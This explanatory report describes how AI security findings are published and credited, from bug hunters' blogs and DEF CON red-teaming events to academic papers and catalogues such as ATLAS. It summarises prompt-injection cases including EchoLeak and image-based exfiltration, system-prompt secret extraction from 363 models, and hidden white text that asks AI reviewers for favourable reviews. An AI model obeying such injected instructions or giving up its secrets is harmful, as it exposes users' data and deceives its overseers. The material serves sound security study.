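Bug hunters build their reputations through published findings and bounty platforms. Most first publish on a personal blog or a security firm's website, and often present the work later at a hacker conference. The best known are Black Hat, a professional conference in Las Vegas each August; DEF CON, a larger and less formal event that follows it; and the Chaos Communication Congress, which a German hackers' association runs after Christmas. Jailbreak researchers usually post a paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, and submit it to an academic conference. In computer science, a paper at a leading conference counts as much as a journal article.

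| Outlet | Who reviews the work | Time until it appears | What the author must show | What counts as credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | Nobody, or friends | Hours | Nothing formal, but readers expect a working demonstration | Links, a vendor's thanks, a named credit in a CVE |
| Company research page | Colleagues | Days, or whenever the vendor finishes its fix | A demonstration, usually with the dates of disclosure | Press coverage and new customers |
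| Hacker conference | A committee that reads a short proposal | A few months | A demonstration on stage | A place on the programme and a recording |
| arXiv | Moderators, who do not check the results | Days | A paper in scholarly form | A dated claim to the idea, and citations |
| Machine learning conference | Several anonymous researchers | About half a year | A new method or finding, compared with earlier ones | A place in the proceedings, and citations |
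| Academic security conference | Several anonymous researchers | Half a year to a year | A new attack, defence or measurement, and ethical conduct | A place in the proceedings, and citations |

Review of self-published work can be very informal. Samoilenko thanked three friends for commenting on the 2023 article about the image leak: a developer with a doctorate in computer science, a security engineer, and the chief executive of Samoilenko's employer. Readers could then check the attack on the website Samoilenko put up.

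Hacker conferences select work from short proposals. AI Village (2026), a community of hackers and data scientists that runs part of DEF CON, asked for poster proposals of at most 250 words. The call closed on 14 June, less than eight weeks before the conference opened on 6 August. Papers for an academic symposium on AI agents and hacking that summer were due on 6 February, more than 19 weeks before it met on 22 June, according to UTEP's *AAAI 2026 Summer Symposium Series*. AI Village did not require applicants to have a university or an employer, but anyone who had attacked a real product had to confirm that they had disclosed the flaw responsibly or had permission to test.

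A place on the programme is weak evidence of quality, because there are so many sessions. The security company Semgrep counted 874 at DEF CON in 2025 in its study of these events, *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026).

Academic authors have to supply assurances that bug hunters rarely include in their posts. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), a paper on automating attacks against agents, has statements on ethics, the use of AI in editing the text, and how to reproduce the results, with the code attached. A bug hunter's post usually has a dated list of messages to and from the vendor, which most jailbreak papers lack.

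### From daily posts to a paper

Rehberger published his 2025 findings on coding agents in nearly every form in the table. He posted the Month of AI Bugs daily in August. *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the paper that followed, lists six events where he presented the work: HITCON in Taiwan and Out of The Box in Bangkok in August, HackAICon in Portugal in September, a summit in San Francisco and BSides Vancouver Island in October, and the Chaos Communication Congress in December. He deposited the paper in Zenodo, a public research repository, on 25 February 2026, nearly seven months after the first post.

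Academics normally write the paper before giving the talk. Rehberger gave the talk first, which suited the subject because programmers were using the vulnerable tools in August and needed the warning then. The paper came too late to warn anyone, but it describes his testing approach, compares the products and gives other researchers a fixed version to cite. Zenodo labels it a conference paper but does not send deposits to reviewers, so the label indicates only where he presented the work.

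Rehberger had already tried to reach academics with his 2024 paper *Trust No AI*, which he hoped would help bridge a gap that "seems to exist between academic and industry security research". The paper's reference list shows how wide that gap was. Of the first 22 entries, twelve are his own posts and talks, and only one, by Greshake and colleagues, is an academic paper on attacks.

### Flaws with brand names

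Security firms came up with the names EchoLeak, ZombieAgent, SalesBleed and Tenable's HackedGPT. At DEF CON in 2026, Stav Cohen of Zenity presented PleaseFix, which the AI Village programme calls "A New Vulnerability Class for 0-Click Takeover". A name makes a flaw easier to discuss, since few people would remember EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. It also advertises the firm that found the flaw, and many of these firms sell protection against the kind of attack they publish.

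Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, counted 35 AI security talks among the conference's 121 briefings, or 29%. The AI security company Straiker published the count on a page that also markets its services with a form for a free AI risk assessment. The 35 include talks on using language models to attack ordinary systems, so the share about attacks on AI is below 29%.

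This motive affects which flaws the public hears about. A firm gains most from publishing a flaw in a product its customers already use, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot or Salesforce, and almost nothing from reporting that a product passed its tests. It also has a reason to prefer flaws that its own product could stop. A missing permission check may be just as dangerous, but the flawed product's vendor can add the check, so customers don't need to buy the firm's product.

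A firm can exaggerate severity by truthfully describing the worst case without saying how likely it is. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) reports that Apostol Vassilev, speaking at Black Hat's AI Summit, cited a "success rate of 100%" in attacks on AI agents by the security company Coalfire. Vassilev works for the US standards agency NIST, which gave the number a government scientist's authority. Such a figure means little without the number of agents and attempts. Wu and colleagues, for instance, reached 100% only by retrying.

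Claims that a class of flaw is new also deserve suspicion. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, an IBM paper based on two tests in 2025, concludes that many agent flaws are "not fundamentally novel" and repeat weaknesses long known in other software. IBM sells security services, but this conclusion does not help it sell a new kind of product.

Three checks limit exaggeration, and each has a weakness:

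- **Vendor confirmation** shows that the flaw existed. But vendors have the opposite motive, as when AWS described its flaws in Kiro as harder to exploit than Rehberger had. An account is most believable where finder and vendor agree, as Aim and Microsoft did on EchoLeak.
- **A CVE entry** gives a flaw a public description and often a severity score, but the vendor often writes both.
- **Independent reproduction** is the strongest check and the rarest, since outsiders cannot repeat an attack on a hosted product once the vendor has fixed it.

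### Novelty and scores

Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral of George Washington University, who had not found the flaw, wrote an academic paper on EchoLeak for a symposium run by AAAI, an AI research association whose symposia are small, workshop-like meetings. Their paper, *EchoLeak* (2025), follows Aim's account closely and credits it throughout. It adds a list of possible defences and matches each step of the attack to standard lists of security risks. The paper appeared in the proceedings on 23 November, more than five months after Aim's post.

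A paper on EchoLeak calls it the first known case in which prompt injection took data from a real AI product, and describes earlier attacks as "largely considered theoretical". That is wrong, since Rehberger had been taking data out of Bing Chat and other products since April 2023. Those were researchers' demonstrations with no known victims, but so was EchoLeak. The paper's background section cites three academic works on prompt injection and a news story about Bing Chat, but none of Rehberger's reports. Readers who learned the history from such papers would think bug hunters started two years later than they did.

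A second paper, *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), went further and described EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration" from a working product. Microsoft had said that no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral had reported the same. The claim came from academics rather than from Aim, which had a commercial reason to exaggerate the damage.

Academic authors also need a result that looks new and a number that looks large. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) hid a random code in the system prompts of 363 models and had an AI agent, steered by a person, try to talk each model into revealing it. They counted a model as leaking if it revealed the code once, however many times it had refused before. The agent succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. They had discarded 17 of the others, and the remaining 50 were still waiting,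 so the study does not record any model as having resisted. The 82% therefore shows how far the campaign had got, and the true share of models that would leak at least once may be higher.

Serpa and colleagues say in the text that they do not estimate a rate for models in general, but readers will mostly remember the title. They also present the study's size as a contribution, since earlier studies of this type covered two to ten models. Many of the extra models are obscure role-play models. Including them is reasonable because people use them, but it makes the percentage a poor guide to the leading assistants.

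Peer review should catch such problems, but it has become a target of indirect prompt injection. Serpa and colleagues list a 2025 case in which researchers at 14 universities put invisible white text in their own papers that asked for a favourable review, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot.

### Citations in both directions

The two groups have read each other's work from early on. Samoilenko's article cites Willison's tweets and the preprint by Greshake and colleagues, which had come out only weeks earlier. In the other direction, Serpa and colleagues cite PromptArmor's post on Slack AI and the security firm Invariant Labs on GitHub's MCP server. Willison's blog, which tags and dates each new data leak, has become an informal index for both groups.

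People also move between the groups. Cohen co-wrote the study of hostile calendar invitations as a Technion researcher before presenting PleaseFix for Zenity. Ben Nassi, who also co-wrote the study, chaired a session at a June 2026 meeting on real-world AI security, where Google Workspace engineers and university researchers both spoke (Stanford, 2026).

Two public records present findings from both groups in a common format. The first is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems started in 2020 by MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue. MITRE bases it on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups, and more than 100 organisations contribute. Each case study breaks an attack into steps and matches them to numbered techniques.

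The entry for Rehberger's theft of a ChatGPT conversation through an image has seven steps. PromptRiskDB's copy, *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration*, credits Embrace The Red and links no CVE. Its entry for the Bing Chat attack by Greshake and colleagues, *Indirect Prompt Injection Threats*, has five steps and credits Saarland University. A blog post and an academic paper thus get the same treatment. Both entries are also labeled "exercise", which marks the attacks as demonstrations and not crimes. *The Chronos Vulnerability* could have benefited from such a label.

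The second is OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, which academics often cite to show that a problem matters. Serpa and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition has a separate entry for leaked system prompts. The list reflects the judgement of the practitioners who compile it, so prompt injection may not cause the most damage even though it ranks first. The numbering also changes between editions. Reddy and Gujral match EchoLeak's steps to the 2023 numbers, although they cite the 2025 edition elsewhere. They list one step under number 8, which was excessive agency in 2023 but is weaknesses in embeddings in 2025.

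### DEF CON's public tests

In August 2023 AI Village and two partners invited the public at DEF CON to attack models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants. They looked for single examples of bad behaviour. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to get faulty mathematics and 45% of those to get false legal information, and that the models were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules. Because participants chose which attempts to submit, these percentages do not show how often the models make such errors.

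For the 2024 event, AI Village no longer accepted single examples. Participants had to submit a set of examples showing that the model regularly departed from its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how it should behave. Suppose a model card states, correctly, that the model handles 98% of requests of some kind properly. Someone who tries 50 such requests still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one failure, and a single failure does not contradict the card. Ten failures in 50 would, because the chance of getting that many from a 2% failure rate is less than one in ten million.

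The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a second model that filtered harmful content. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 people took part and filed 200 reports. A panel from the model's safety programme judged each report in a "mini-peer review". The panel most often rejected reports that gave one proof of concept for a known type of failure, which was the kind of report bug hunters were used to supplying.

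The panel then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. Hackers could mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of the first day jailbreaks no longer qualified for the $50 prize. One security engineer found both rulings frustrating but kept going, learned to build larger demonstrations and left with $2,350. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts.

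The reports also exposed a mistake by the organisers. WildGuard was supposed to trigger a guaranteed refusal when it detected a harmful request, but the event's setup only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants could not see this, so they attributed some flaws to the model that came from the software around it.

In February 2025 the organisers of DEF CON and the University of Chicago published DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a report for policymakers on the 2024 conference. Its first main section is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Red teaming originally meant having a team play the enemy, which in computer security usually meant breaking into an organisation's network. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that in AI the term had come to mean testing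 a model by writing prompts. The two tests need different skills, and neither can replace the other.

Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, argues in the Almanack that when governments ask companies to red-team their models before release, the companies in practice run tests for known problems. No team can think of every use of a general-purpose model, and nobody can say what counts as a failure unless the documentation states the model's purpose. Cattell wants clear model cards and a permanent system for outsiders to report, with statistical proof, when a model departs from its card, similar to the shared system that the CVE catalogue gave ordinary software in 1999. The Almanack adds that "a collection of great hacks" has not made AI systems secure.

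Cattell organised both events and, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, called the first "misnamed", so this is partly self-criticism. The demand for statistics makes more sense for false or offensive answers than for hijacked agents, because a single theft is enough to prove that an agent is flawed. The complaint about great hacks applies to both, since Microsoft repaired EchoLeak and then had to repair three similar chains in 2026. A year after the first Almanack, the University of Chicago (2026) announced the second, which found that global standards for AI red teaming were still "largely performative".

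AI Village devoted its 2026 programme mainly to agents and excluded jailbreaks that did not involve them. It also held its first poster session, a format it took from research conferences, and invited reproductions and negative results, which security firms and machine learning conferences have little reason to reward. In an abstract in AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026), Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin describe an attack that spreads from one agent to another through shared services such as Slack. They counted a test as a success only if the second agent used a tool as the attacker intended, which happened in 21 of 26 tests.
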